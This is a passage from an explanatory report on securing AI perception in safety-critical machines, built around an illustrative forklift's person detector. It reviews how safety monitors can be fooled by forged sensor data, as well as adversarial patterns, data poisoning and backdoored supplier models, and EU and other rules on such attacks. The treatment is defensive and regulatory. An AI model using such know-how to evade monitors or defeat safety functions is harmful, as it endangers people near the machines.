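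Safety monitors come from a field that dealt mostly with accidents. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) notes that the monitors built into vehicle controllers have historically assumed that their inputs are trustworthy. An attacker who feeds false distances to the forklift's lidar therefore defeats the monitor without touching its software. Checks against the laws of motion make this harder. If the wheels are turning at 2.8 metres per second and the distances to all the racks stay the same, the lidar data must be old or forged, and the truck should stop. But a careful attacker can forge distances that match the truck's motion. Ranjbar and colleagues cite research in which well-timed manipulation of satellite positioning signals fooled even vehicles with redundant sensors.

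The safe state also depends on the machine. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an automatic system that prevents crashes into the ground with a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre. Some designs continuously compute a safe path from the aircraft's current position, so that the aircraft can always revert to the most recent one. A ventilator has to keep the patient breathing, so its fallback might be a fixed rhythm and an alarm for the staff. Too much or too little insulin is dangerous, so the best fallback for an insulin pump may be a fixed dose that a doctor has set in advance. Even for a car, an emergency stop is not always safe. Cao and colleagues note that the vehicle behind may not brake in time.

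The fallback in these machines needs working sensors, power and some control software of its own, and an attacker can target all of them. A forklift's fallback can be much simpler, such as a spring that applies the brake when the power fails.

Even where stopping is safe, it can disrupt work. A life-size photograph of a person taped to a rack may be enough to trigger the forklift's detector. If each truck stops six times an hour and takes two minutes to release, the warehouse loses a fifth of its working time. Managers may then switch the protection off, which would help an attacker who wants a collision. Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, warn that excessive false alarms can create new hazards. Nesti and colleagues made the rover's side zones smaller because larger ones would have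 caused many false stops in the narrow corridor. The forklift can reduce the disruption by slowing down for doubtful detections and stopping fully only at close range, but an attacker can exploit this behaviour too.

### Whether architecture can replace a robust model

The model's robustness may seem unimportant if the monitor is good enough. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues describe how AI that can't be developed to existing safety standards can still be used if a monitor checks every output. The monitor then becomes the safety function, and the AI doesn't have to meet the standards. Their oldest examples include railway interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, at the highest of four levels of safety integrity. Zheng and colleagues likewise argue that powerful models can contribute to a machine without every safety claim depending on the models being right.

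Railway interlocking is easier to monitor than perception, because engineers can write down in advance which combinations of signals and routes are safe. A monitor can also easily compare a speed with a limit. But to check the answer "there is no person here", it would have to find people itself, which is the task that required a trained model. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If a pedestrian is missing from the machine's description of its surroundings, every later check may be formally correct but rely on a wrong description.

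*Perception Simplex* offers a partial solution by reducing the task to detecting obstacles, because a car doesn't need to know what an object is to avoid hitting it. Conventional geometric methods can find obstacles in lidar data, and engineers can analyse these methods in a way they can't analyse a neural network. So some perception tasks have a simple independent check, provided that the machine can treat all obstacles alike.

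For the forklift's emergency brake, a monitor is a better investment than a more robust detector. If an attack hides a person from the detector in 40 per cent of encounters and the monitor misses 1 per cent of those people, the truck fails to brake in 0.4 per cent of encounters. To match that without a monitor, the maker would have to cut the attack's success rate against the detector a hundredfold, and no known training method comes close.

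The detector remains useful for tasks that depend on recognising people, such as keeping three metres from a colleague but only a few centimetres from a pallet. An attacker who defeats it removes that extra margin, even if the monitor still prevents most collisions. Other tasks consist entirely of recognition. If a car misreads a speed limit sign, lidar can't correct the error, because it measures the distance to the sign but provides no information about the number on it. Unless the car's map contains the limit, its safety depends on how robust the model is.

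## What laws and standards require of makers

The forklift maker chose its requirements, tests and safety monitor by weighing risks against costs, but the law limits parts of that choice. According to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* (2025), EU law sets essential health and safety requirements that every machine must meet and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write. These standards are voluntary, but once the EU has cited one in its Official Journal, a product made to that standard is presumed to conform with the law, as iTeh Standards explains. Guidance such as NCSC's guidelines does not create this presumption, though a maker can use such guidance to show that it knew the state of the art.

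### What the AI Act asks about attacks

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties on high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product requires third-party conformity assessment, a check before sale by an independent organisation called a notified body.

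Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must resist unauthorised people who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the poisoning of training data, the poisoning of pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The first three correspond closely to the mislabelled images, the supplier's backdoored model and the patterned jacket. The article also mentions flaws in the model. It does not list prompt injection, but its general duty covers a hidden instruction that changes a model's output.

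The article sets no numerical threshold that a tester could check. It requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the maker must decide whether that means 300 test runs with a dummy or 3,000. This flexibility is necessary because no known training method eliminates evasion, and a strict duty to eliminate it would rule out every camera-based detector. The flexibility probably also lets a maker count a safety monitor among the measures that control an attack.

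### How machinery left the AI Act's high-risk regime

AI in products was due to come under these duties in August 2027. Standards and national authorities were not ready, so legislators postponed the high-risk rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the same dates. The wording of Article 15 did not change.

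The Omnibus changed more for machinery, moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act annex that lists EU product laws. For products in Section A, which include medical devices, lifts and toys, the Act's high-risk rules apply alongside the product law. For those in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, only a few provisions of the Act apply directly, and Article 15 is not one of them. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the move as a short-notice amendment that long remained contentious.

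To restore the safeguards, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation), which must apply by 2 August 2028. The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 15, and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The European Parliament or the Council can stop it by objecting within two months, or four if either extends the period. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, makers can gain a presumption of conformity by following those written for the AI Act.

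Supporters see this as a way to avoid duplicate work. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that, under the new arrangement, a manufacturer should not need separate conformity assessments for the AI component under the AI Act and for the complete machine. A government assessment published by the Northern Ireland Assembly reports that industry received the Omnibus well.

The European Trade Union Confederation objects in Social Europe that the AI Act already had mechanisms against duplication. It did, and the Omnibus itself lists three, including one that lets a maker assess AI risks as part of its existing risk management. The unions also fear that the Commission will weaken the safeguards as it transfers them. They point out that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot replace a missing one.

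Their article also describes a "two-year limbo" for machinery, but the high-risk rules for lifts and medical devices don't apply before August 2028 either. Machinery is at a disadvantage mainly if the Commission is late. The rules for a medical device are already law and will start on schedule regardless, while the corresponding rules for a forklift won't exist until the Commission adopts them, and there is no fallback if it misses the deadline.

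The unions also worried that lawmakers might define "safety component" so narrowly that it would exclude a forklift's emergency brake. That has not happened so far. The European Union settled on a definition that covers any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and any whose failure endangers people or property. The definition excludes AI used only for convenience or for non-safety aspects of user assistance, but a maker can't use this exclusion by calling its emergency brake a driver aid, because the brake's failure would endanger people.

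### Tampering and the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The older Machinery Directive governs every machine placed on the market up to and including 19 January. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* states that there is no transition period in which makers may choose between the two.

Two of the new requirements deal with attackers. Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, requires that connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, "does not lead to a hazardous situation" (quoted in IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*). According to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), makers must also identify and protect the software and data on which compliance depends. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software. On the forklift, the signature check and a log of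 every installed model would meet much of this section.

Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. This is wider than protection against corruption because it also covers a person who wears a patterned jacket to defeat the brake. The maker judges in its risk assessment whether such an attempt is reasonably foreseeable, and published demonstrations make it hard to argue that it is not. Poisoning fits the wording less clearly because it happens before the truck exists, but it also produces a control system that an outsider can cause to fail.

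The same section requires a log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, which must cover five years from each upload. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within their defined task and range of movement, and record data on safety-related decisions. The union confederation ETUC stated in Social Europe that the regulation contains no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the AI Act's. This is fair if it means that the regulation's AI obligations are not equivalent to the Act's, rather than that it has none. In an earlier paper, ETUC credited the regulation with expressly addressing AI.

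Makers do not yet have a full set of standards for these requirements. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record a review of about 670 existing standards, and the Commission will add restrictions to those that do not cover new requirements such as AI safety. A new standard on protection against corruption, EN 50742, was due for publication in October 2026. IBF Solutions reports that it reached final draft, but it will create a presumption of conformity only if it is cited in the Official Journal. In the meantime, Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and also to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

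### Vulnerabilities and the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or Cyber Resilience Act, covers almost all products with software that can connect to a device or network, including forklifts. It exempts cars, medical devices and certified aircraft because they have their own rules.

Most of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027. From then on, a maker must assess a product's cybersecurity risks, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, draw up a bill of materials for its software and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Makers have had reporting duties since 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms. A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product has 24 hours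 to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification.

The reporting duty also covers products already sold. If someone sends false models to the 2,000 forklifts through an unprotected update channel, the maker now has to report it, a year before the Act requires it to build a secure channel.

It is less clear how the Act applies to patterns that fool a detector. A competent team can find such a pattern for almost any detector, so a maker that tests thoroughly will almost always know of one. But the Act counts a vulnerability as exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. If the lidar monitor stops the truck anyway, the maker can reasonably argue that the pattern is not exploitable. Without a monitor, a maker that finds such a pattern in its tests could hardly sell the truck in good conscience or justify a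 declaration of conformity.

A high-risk AI system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but only to the extent that the maker's declaration of conformity covers them. A declaration that ignores evasion and poisoning attacks should therefore not be enough.

### The quarrel over two deadlines

The Machinery Regulation applies almost eleven months before the Cyber Resilience Act, and this gap has caused a dispute. Four industry federations, among them FEM, which represents makers of materials-handling equipment, asked the Commission to postpone the machinery rules on cybersecurity to 11 December 2027. At first they also asked for at least 24 more months before AI safety functions needed third-party assessment. According to IBF Solutions, they dropped that request in early 2026 without giving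 a reason.

Their revised paper, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), puts the cost of compliance at more than one million euros for each platform architecture, the common technical base of a family of machines. The items it lists add up to 1.33 million:

| Item | Euros |
|---|---|
| Mapping the applicable standards | 20,000 |
| Training | 30,000 |
| Gap analysis | 20,000 |
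| Risk analysis | 60,000 |
| Revisions by six full-time staff over two years | 1,200,000 |

Staff who revise the product account for nine tenths of the total, and training for about 2 per cent. The paper does not separate out the work that the Cyber Resilience Act will require anyway, so it is unclear from the total how much a postponement would save. In a more relevant estimate, the federations expect duplicated safety and security requirements to add five million euros for certain manufacturers with up to 30 ranges of machines. Both estimates come from the federations, which collected the figures to support their request.

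In its reply to the first version of the request, ETUC said that companies that had not prepared since the new rules were announced would not do so if given more time. It added that buyers would be unable to tell protected machines from unprotected ones, and that the Cyber Resilience Act does not fully cover the machinery requirements. The forklift supports the last point, since a maker can comply with every rule on updates and vulnerability reports and still sell a truck that fails to brake for someone wearing a patterned jacket.

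CECE's *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting* reports that a few member states and a consumer association also opposed the delay. In April 2026 the Commission told its expert group that it did not foresee a postponement. The Omnibus then amended the Machinery Regulation but left its application date unchanged, and in August EUROGIP still listed that date as 20 January 2027.

### Cars, medical devices and aircraft

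Car makers have worked under binding security rules for longer. UN Regulation No. 155 has applied in the EU to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. An authority approves a vehicle type only if the maker has a certified system for managing cybersecurity from development to use on the road and has assessed the risks to that type. Many makers use ISO/SAE 21434 for this assessment. The regulation's list of threats dates from 2020 and does not mention trained models. It does include manipulating what a sensor measures, for example by holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor. An assessor could treat a printed pattern in front of a camera as the same kind of threat, but the regulation does not require this.

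Since 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a software bill of materials. The law addresses software in general. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration, which approves the devices, published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that lists data poisoning, evasion and model theft as threats to consider. Such guidance is a recommendation, even when final.

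An insulin pump with AI faces more explicit law in the EU, because medical devices stayed in Section A and Article 15 will apply to them directly from August 2028. Two provisions may reduce that effect. By August 2027 the Commission is to specify where existing product law protects people equally well, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply. A maker that has sold at least one unit of a device model before August 2028 can also keep selling it under the old rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives makers a reason not to retrain an old detector or dosing model, even when retraining would make it more secure.

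The European Union amended seven articles of its basic aviation law to require the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components under those articles. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on a first proposal for specifications on trustworthy AI. Aviation organisations already have general duties to manage information security, but a specific duty to protect an aircraft's trained model from evasion is still in preparation.

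### The British code and the duty to train staff

The most detailed text on AI security is voluntary. In January 2025 the British government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, whose 13 principles cover a system from design to the end of its life. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification and then into the European standard on securing AI. The code and the standard both list poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the threats that set AI apart from other software. The standard uses the word "shall" for its main provisions, but these bind only organisations that claim to follow it or have promised a customer that they will.

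The code's first principle requires organisations to include AI security in their cybersecurity training, review that content regularly and tailor it to staff roles. Developers must learn secure coding and system design specific to AI, with a focus on preventing vulnerabilities in models. For the forklift, the data scientist who handles the images would take one course and the embedded developer who loads the model would take another.

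The closest thing to such a legal duty is in the AI Act. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required providers and users of AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so companies must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Legislators justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. AI literacy means understanding AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms well enough to make informed decisions. A company could plausibly meet the duty with a general course that doesn't cover adversarial patches.

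The AI literacy duty in Article 4 may also disappear for the people who need it most. Only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 4 is not one of them. The delegated act for machinery does not have to reflect it either. Read literally, the law will stop requiring AI literacy for work on a forklift's person detector once the detector counts as high-risk in August 2028, but will still require it for staff who use an office chatbot. Probably no one intended this, and the Commission could close the gap in the delegated act.

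| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Wording on attacks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, applies to AI in Section A products from 2 August 2028 | Names poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks |
| Machinery Regulation | Law, applies from 20 January 2027 | General: corruption, malicious attempts |
| Delegated act on AI in machinery | Must apply by 2 August 2028 | Has to reflect Article 15 |
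| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duty in force, most of the rest from 11 December 2027 | General requirements for all products |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | In force | General, includes manipulated sensor data |
| US law on medical devices | In force | General, with AI attacks named in draft guidance |
| EU aviation law | In force, AI specifications in preparation | Future rules must take Article 15 into account |
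| British code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Name poisoning and prompt injection |

### What binds the forklift maker

In early December 2026, the forklift maker still sells its trucks under the Machinery Directive, which requires control systems to withstand external influences but does not mention attackers. The maker must report exploited vulnerabilities and support its staff's AI literacy. If the trucks receive updates by radio over the internet, they have also been subject to EU rules for connected radio equipment since August 2025, but these rules protect networks, personal data and payments rather than the people near the truck. No binding rule yet explicitly requires this maker to test its detector against evasion.

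From 20 January 2027, every newly sold truck must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts. The maker must also find out whether it needs a notified body to assess the truck. Such third-party assessment is always mandatory for safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Gowling WLG takes this to include any machine learning used for safety, while the industry federations call the meaning unsettled. A model that never changes between updates does not evolve by itself in the ordinary sense. The maker does not allow its trucks to learn on their own, a rule it adopted to prevent poisoning. On a narrow reading, this rule would also mean that the maker does not need the mandatory assessment.

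Makers that keep a model fixed may still need outside assessment, because the regulation has a second list of products, which includes protective devices that detect people. According to the Commission's expert group, makers may certify products on this list without a notified body only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. As long as such standards are missing for AI, a detector on this list needs outside assessment. ETUC points out that notified bodies can do this work without harmonised standards, provided they have shown that their procedures follow the state of the art and their staff are competent.

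The answer also matters for 2028, because the new AI requirements for machinery will cover only high-risk systems, and that status depends on whether the product requires third-party assessment. If it does, the maker will have to meet requirements that reflect Article 15 by 2 August 2028 and address attacks such as evasion and poisoning. If it does not, the general wording on malicious attempts will remain the main rule for the jacket. In either case, the rest of the Cyber Resilience Act will have applied since December 2027.

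These requirements do not apply to most of the 2,000 trucks already in use. If a warehouse has two forklifts of the same model, one first sold on 19 January 2027 and the other a day later, the law requires only the second to keep a record of every version of the detector it has run.

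## Obstacles that remain even for developers who know the risks

The 2,000 trucks already sold will stay in use for years, and even engineers who understand every attack may be unable to protect them all. Suppose 600 of the trucks belong to an older series with a slower onboard computer, no lidar and no protected storage for a key. A more robust detector, a safety monitor and a signature check each need hardware that this series lacks.

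According to CISA, much of the older equipment in industrial plants lacks standard data formats and computing power. To monitor a twenty-year-old pump with an AI model, the owner may have to add a computer that translates the pump's readings, which gives intruders another device to attack.

The European Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act makes some allowance for such limits. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), an old design or a long service life does not exempt a product. But if a requirement is incompatible with the product's nature, the maker can document the problem, assess the risk and compensate in another way. A maker that still sells the older series after December 2027 might, for example, have technicians install updates by cable after checking each file's hash.

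New trucks also have limited computing power. The camera delivers 20 images a second, so the onboard computer has 50 milliseconds for each. Suppose the present detector needs 35 milliseconds and a more robust one needs 70. If the computer works through every image in order, it falls behind by almost 0.3 seconds every second, and within three seconds the delay exceeds the 0.8 seconds the truck has to spare. The computer can skip images, but it then processes only 14 a second, and the safety engineer has to show again that this is enough. Running the model in a remote data centre may not help, because sending the images there also takes time.

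### When a security fix reopens the safety evidence

Safety evidence applies to the version that engineers tested. *Patchlings* (Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conventional firmware update for a car often requires months of re-validation under ISO 26262. During those months, attackers can exploit a flaw that the maker already knows how to fix. Updates also can't reach some control units deep inside a vehicle, and an interrupted update can leave a unit unusable.

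Liu and colleagues, from the University of California, Irvine, and Bosch, try to keep each fix small enough to check quickly. Developers put placeholders into the firmware before the car goes on sale. When the program reaches one, it checks whether a patch exists for that place and the task it is running. The patch can add code and keep or skip the original section, but it can't jump into the middle of that section. Each task also has reserve time, which must cover the patch's longest possible running time so that the task still meets its deadline. Engineers can then concentrate on the tasks that the patch affects.

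On a test board, a patch ran in less than four microseconds, and the mechanism made the firmware 6 to 7 per cent larger. The expected saving in validation time is still unconfirmed, because Liu and colleagues leave certification to car makers and their suppliers.

A trained model has no such small section to replace. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) contrasts a learned controller with the safety shield around it, which has much the same role as the forklift's monitor. Engineers can calculate new settings for the shield directly, but to change the controller they have to fine-tune it on a little data, retrain it from scratch, or design and train a new one.

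Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, study a side effect of such updates, "negative flips", which are inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If $F_+$ is the number of errors an update corrects and $F_-$ the number it introduces, then

$$E_{\text{new}} = E_{\text{old}} - F_{+} + F_{-}.$$

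Suppose the old detector fails in 50 of 1,000 test scenes and the new one fails in 30. The update may have fixed 20 failures and introduced none, or fixed 45 and introduced 25. The total is the same in both cases, but in the second the truck no longer brakes in 25 scenes where it used to.

Angioni and colleagues found that when they replaced image classifiers with more robust ones, attacks succeeded on some images where they had failed before. Their remedy penalises the new model during training for losing robustness that the old one had. This reduced the number of newly vulnerable images, but it can't guarantee that any particular image stays protected.

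*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing each new version of an AI system with its predecessor. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.) Comparing the versions scene by scene helps reveal negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Averages can hide them.

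*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI in physical machines, proposes analysing the impact of a change before deciding how much to retest. A minor change may need only targeted tests, while a change to core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system. It is difficult to know which kind of change retraining a model has made. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that "successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update", and describes the direct evidence for automatic re-certification of continuously updated systems as sparse. For now, engineers have to judge which earlier tests are still valid.

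The Cyber Resilience Act raises a similar question, because a "substantial modification" turns an existing product into a new one that needs a fresh conformity assessment. A security update normally doesn't have this effect, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. It can if it changes the product's purpose or brings risks that the original assessment did not foresee, for instance by adding an interface that outsiders can reach. Even then, Orrick notes, the maker need not repeat tests for aspects the modification doesn't affect. A programmer can often show which aspects those are when the change is to ordinary code, but this is much harder when a detector has been retrained.

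Makers also can't avoid a new assessment by shipping a major new function together with a security fix, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by Springlex (2024). If the forklift maker wants its detector to recognise bicycles as well, it should release the security fix separately.

### Opaque suppliers and divided responsibility

The forklift's detector started as a supplier's pre-trained model. Suppose researchers discover that a public collection of images contains a backdoor. The maker asks the supplier whether it used the collection, but the supplier won't say because it treats its training data as a trade secret, or can't say because it kept no records. The maker can't tell whether the trucks are affected. It could start again from another supplier's model, but it would have to repeat the safety tests, even though the current detector may have no backdoor.

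CISA warns that a lack of transparency can hide functions that make external connections or change normal engineering workflows. It wants vendors to notify customers on finding signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Customers can secure these notices through better contracts, but a contract cannot provide records that the vendor never made.

Companies often have little choice but to trust suppliers. For *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features*, Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 professionals from 15 companies, including some who develop software for cars, medical devices and manufacturing. Twenty of them relied on the security practices of frameworks and service providers. One project manager said that with such providers "you never know what's going on there", but hoped that they followed best practice. The study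 concerns software in general. A buyer can at least test an ordinary software library against its documentation, but no documentation lists everything a trained model does.

Companies can also each do their own job and still leave a risk that none of them takes responsibility for. Suppose an integrator connects the trucks to a warehouse's network so that fleet software can adjust the detector's danger zone. A year later, an intruder uses the connection to shrink the zone to a few centimetres. The maker had tested the truck without the connection. The integrator had checked that the zone changed on command, and the warehouse operator had assumed that someone else had considered attacks.

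Under the Commission's guidance, a company that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the company is responsible only for the part it changed if the modification doesn't affect the security of the whole product. An integrator that added a network device to a truck would argue that it changed only that part, and the maker would reply that the device controls when the truck brakes. Their lawyers would need the engineers to settle this, and the engineers may not have written down how the two parts depend on each other. Such disputes are one reason CISA wants roles agreed in advance.

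### What German software companies report

Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025), in *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*, asked 19 specialists from 12 companies in Germany what makes secure development hard. Ten were managers, six were architects and three were developers. Two worked in the car industry, two in public transport, and the rest in sectors such as finance, energy and software services. The questions were about secure software in general, not AI. Mattukat and colleagues sorted the answers into 13 challenges in three groups.

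| Group | Challenges, with number of mentions | Reported total |
|---|---|---|
| Processes and organisation | High costs 7, poorly adapted processes 6, extra workload 6, lack of security awareness 6, conflicts over priorities 5, separated responsibilities 3 | 34 |
| Complexity | Complexity of security itself 12, continuous change 8, variety of technologies 5, regulation 5, infrastructure 2 | 32 |
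| Knowledge and staff | Lack of experts 3, lack of expertise 2 | 5 |

Processes and organisation came up most often, by a small margin. The six counts in that group add up to 33, so there is a small error somewhere. The order also depends on how the obstacles are grouped. If lack of awareness counted as a lack of knowledge, complexity would come first and knowledge and staff would have 11 mentions. Mattukat and colleagues add that several interviewees implied a lack of experts without naming it, which the count of three doesn't include. The study is therefore decent evidence that organisation is a serious obstacle, but only weak evidence that staffing is a minor one.

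The interviews reveal more about how security gives way to other priorities. One manager said that customers never say they don't need security, but often put new features first. Another participant's customer had a need-to-know policy, so teams failed to share good solutions. In the study by Hermann and colleagues, 22 of 26 participants likewise described security as important, but less so than functionality. A forklift customer might react the same way to an update that makes the detector more resistant to attack but also makes the truck stop more often.

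### Requirements that nobody wrote or updated

A tester can only check requirements that somebody has written down. Nineteen of Hermann and colleagues' participants said that projects usually lack security requirements at the start, and none of the others disagreed. One participant described a customer who "wanted security" for a medical device but could not name an attack that the device should withstand. Participants from regulated fields, such as the car industry, more often began with a well-defined list of security requirements.

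Even a good list of requirements for an AI component can become outdated. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers about the systems vehicles use to perceive their surroundings. "Requirements debt" is the build-up of incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements, which causes more work later. This debt can arise when a retrained model no longer behaves as its specification describes. New versions can also appear faster than engineers re-certify them, creating a backlog of tests. When a team replaces a sensor, it may postpone recalibrating the software that combines the sensors' data.

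New functions also bring expectations that nobody writes down. Suppose the forklift maker adds a forecast of where people will walk, so that the truck can slow down earlier. Everyone assumes that a printed pattern must not distort the forecast. But the written requirement still describes a standing dummy, so the truck passes all 300 test runs without anyone testing the forecast against an attacker.

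Saeeda and Abraham conclude that threats to connected perception systems can change faster than the protections against them, leaving security requirements outdated. This is plausible, but their evidence on security consists of remarks by a few participants, one of whom noted that attackers could manipulate a model by changing its weights. They did not measure how much of this requirements debt the companies had, or whether it had made any attack possible. In their view, the debt builds up mainly because AI development moves faster than the work on requirements, not because of negligence alone. If so, even careful teams would accumulate it unless they review the security requirements at every retraining.

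### No agreed measure of "secure enough"

Buyers have no common scale for comparing the results of tests against adversarial patterns. Suppose two forklift makers each report 300 successful runs. One gave two students a week to develop the patterns, and the other gave specialists three months, so the second truck has passed a much harder test even though the reported number is the same.

Makers have the same problem internally. If the security engineer asks for another month of attack tests, the project manager can reasonably ask what result would be good enough, and there is no standard answer. Hermann and colleagues found that a lack of security metrics makes it harder to set priorities. Two of their interviewees said the need for maintenance often became apparent only after someone had discovered or exploited a vulnerability. According to CISA, current international AI standards are mostly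 written for office IT, not industrial plants.

The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't specify how many patterns a security engineer should test. Orrick explains that, under the Commission's guidance, a maker must measure its product against a regulatory threshold, an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity for the risks, regardless of its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. A company therefore can't simply declare a cheap solution sufficient.

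### A known weakness in the forklift

Suppose someone publishes a pattern that hides a person from version 8 of the detector in 40 per cent of encounters. The 1,400 newer trucks have a lidar monitor, but the 600 older ones don't. The safety evidence for version 8 comes from 300 test runs in each of 40 situations, such as a kneeling person or poor light. At 12 runs an hour and 40 hours a week, repeating all 12,000 runs on one track would take 25 weeks. Repeating only the runs for the six situations that seem most affected would take just under four weeks. All these figures are illustrative assumptions.

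| Choice | Cost | Remaining problem | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep version 8 and warn customers | Very little at first | On the older trucks, only the driver can correct the error | Maker's management |
| Limit the older trucks to 1.4 metres per second | Journeys take up to twice as long | The pattern still works, but a collision has a quarter of the energy | Maker offers the limit, operator accepts it |
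| Widen the monitor's margins on the newer trucks | More needless stops, a retest of the monitor | Older trucks remain exposed | Safety engineer |
| Fit a lidar monitor to the older trucks | 600 sensors, installation and new safety tests | Many trucks have to wait for months | Maker's management and operators |
| Fine-tune the model and test six situations | About four weeks of testing | The model may have become worse in the other 34 | Management, advised by safety and security engineers |
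| Retrain the model and repeat every test | 25 weeks of testing | Version 8 stays in use in the meantime | Management, and an outside assessor if the truck needs one |

The security engineer will probably want to release a fine-tuned model after four weeks, because anyone can print the pattern. The safety engineer will want all 40 situations tested first, because a new error could injure people even in warehouses where there is no attacker. Which of them is right depends on how often people will meet the pattern in the next five months, and nobody can estimate that well. A manager responsible for both safety and security should make the decision and record the reasons.

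A sensible maker would combine several of the choices. It can offer the speed limit for the older trucks immediately, since this does not change the model and is easy to reverse. After the targeted tests, it can install the fine-tuned model on some of the newer trucks while the remaining tests continue, since the monitor on those trucks would limit the harm from a new error. But the operators own the older trucks, and some may refuse to halve their speed to guard against an attack that has not yet happened.

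### What earlier decisions would change

Some practitioners would say that companies face many of these obstacles because they think about security too late. One architect told Mattukat and colleagues that adding security later "simply does not work", and nine participants in Hermann and colleagues' study said that delay increases the risk of problems. These are experienced people's opinions, and neither study compared projects that started security work early with projects that started it late. Still, how each obstacle arises gives some idea of how much an early start would help.

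Starting security work early would help most with hardware and timing, because the first specification can still include a faster computer or protected storage. This benefits the next series of trucks but not the 600 existing ones. Conventional patching would also become easier, because developers could add the placeholders that Liu and colleagues use, which have to be in the firmware before release. The maker, the integrator and the operator can agree on their roles before anyone connects a truck to a network. Early work can also produce a good first list of requirements, which will need updating as the model changes.

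Early design work makes retraining easier if it gives the safety function to a monitor that doesn't depend on the model, because much of the safety evidence then remains valid when the model changes. Tasks that consist entirely of recognition have no such monitor, so each new model will need substantial retesting however early the maker starts.

The problem of opaque suppliers would shrink only partly. Before committing to a supplier, the maker can look for one that documents its training data, but that supplier must also offer a suitable model. There is also no agreed measure of "secure enough", and a single maker can't set one. A company that starts attack tests in the first month will probably find more weaknesses, but it still won't have an agreed point at which to stop testing.

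## What developers know about attacks on AI

The forklift's engineers must know what a published pattern can do to their detector before they can choose between a four-week retest and a 25-week one. The knowledge gap is the difference between what developers of AI components know about AI security and what their work requires, and its size depends on what counts as knowing.

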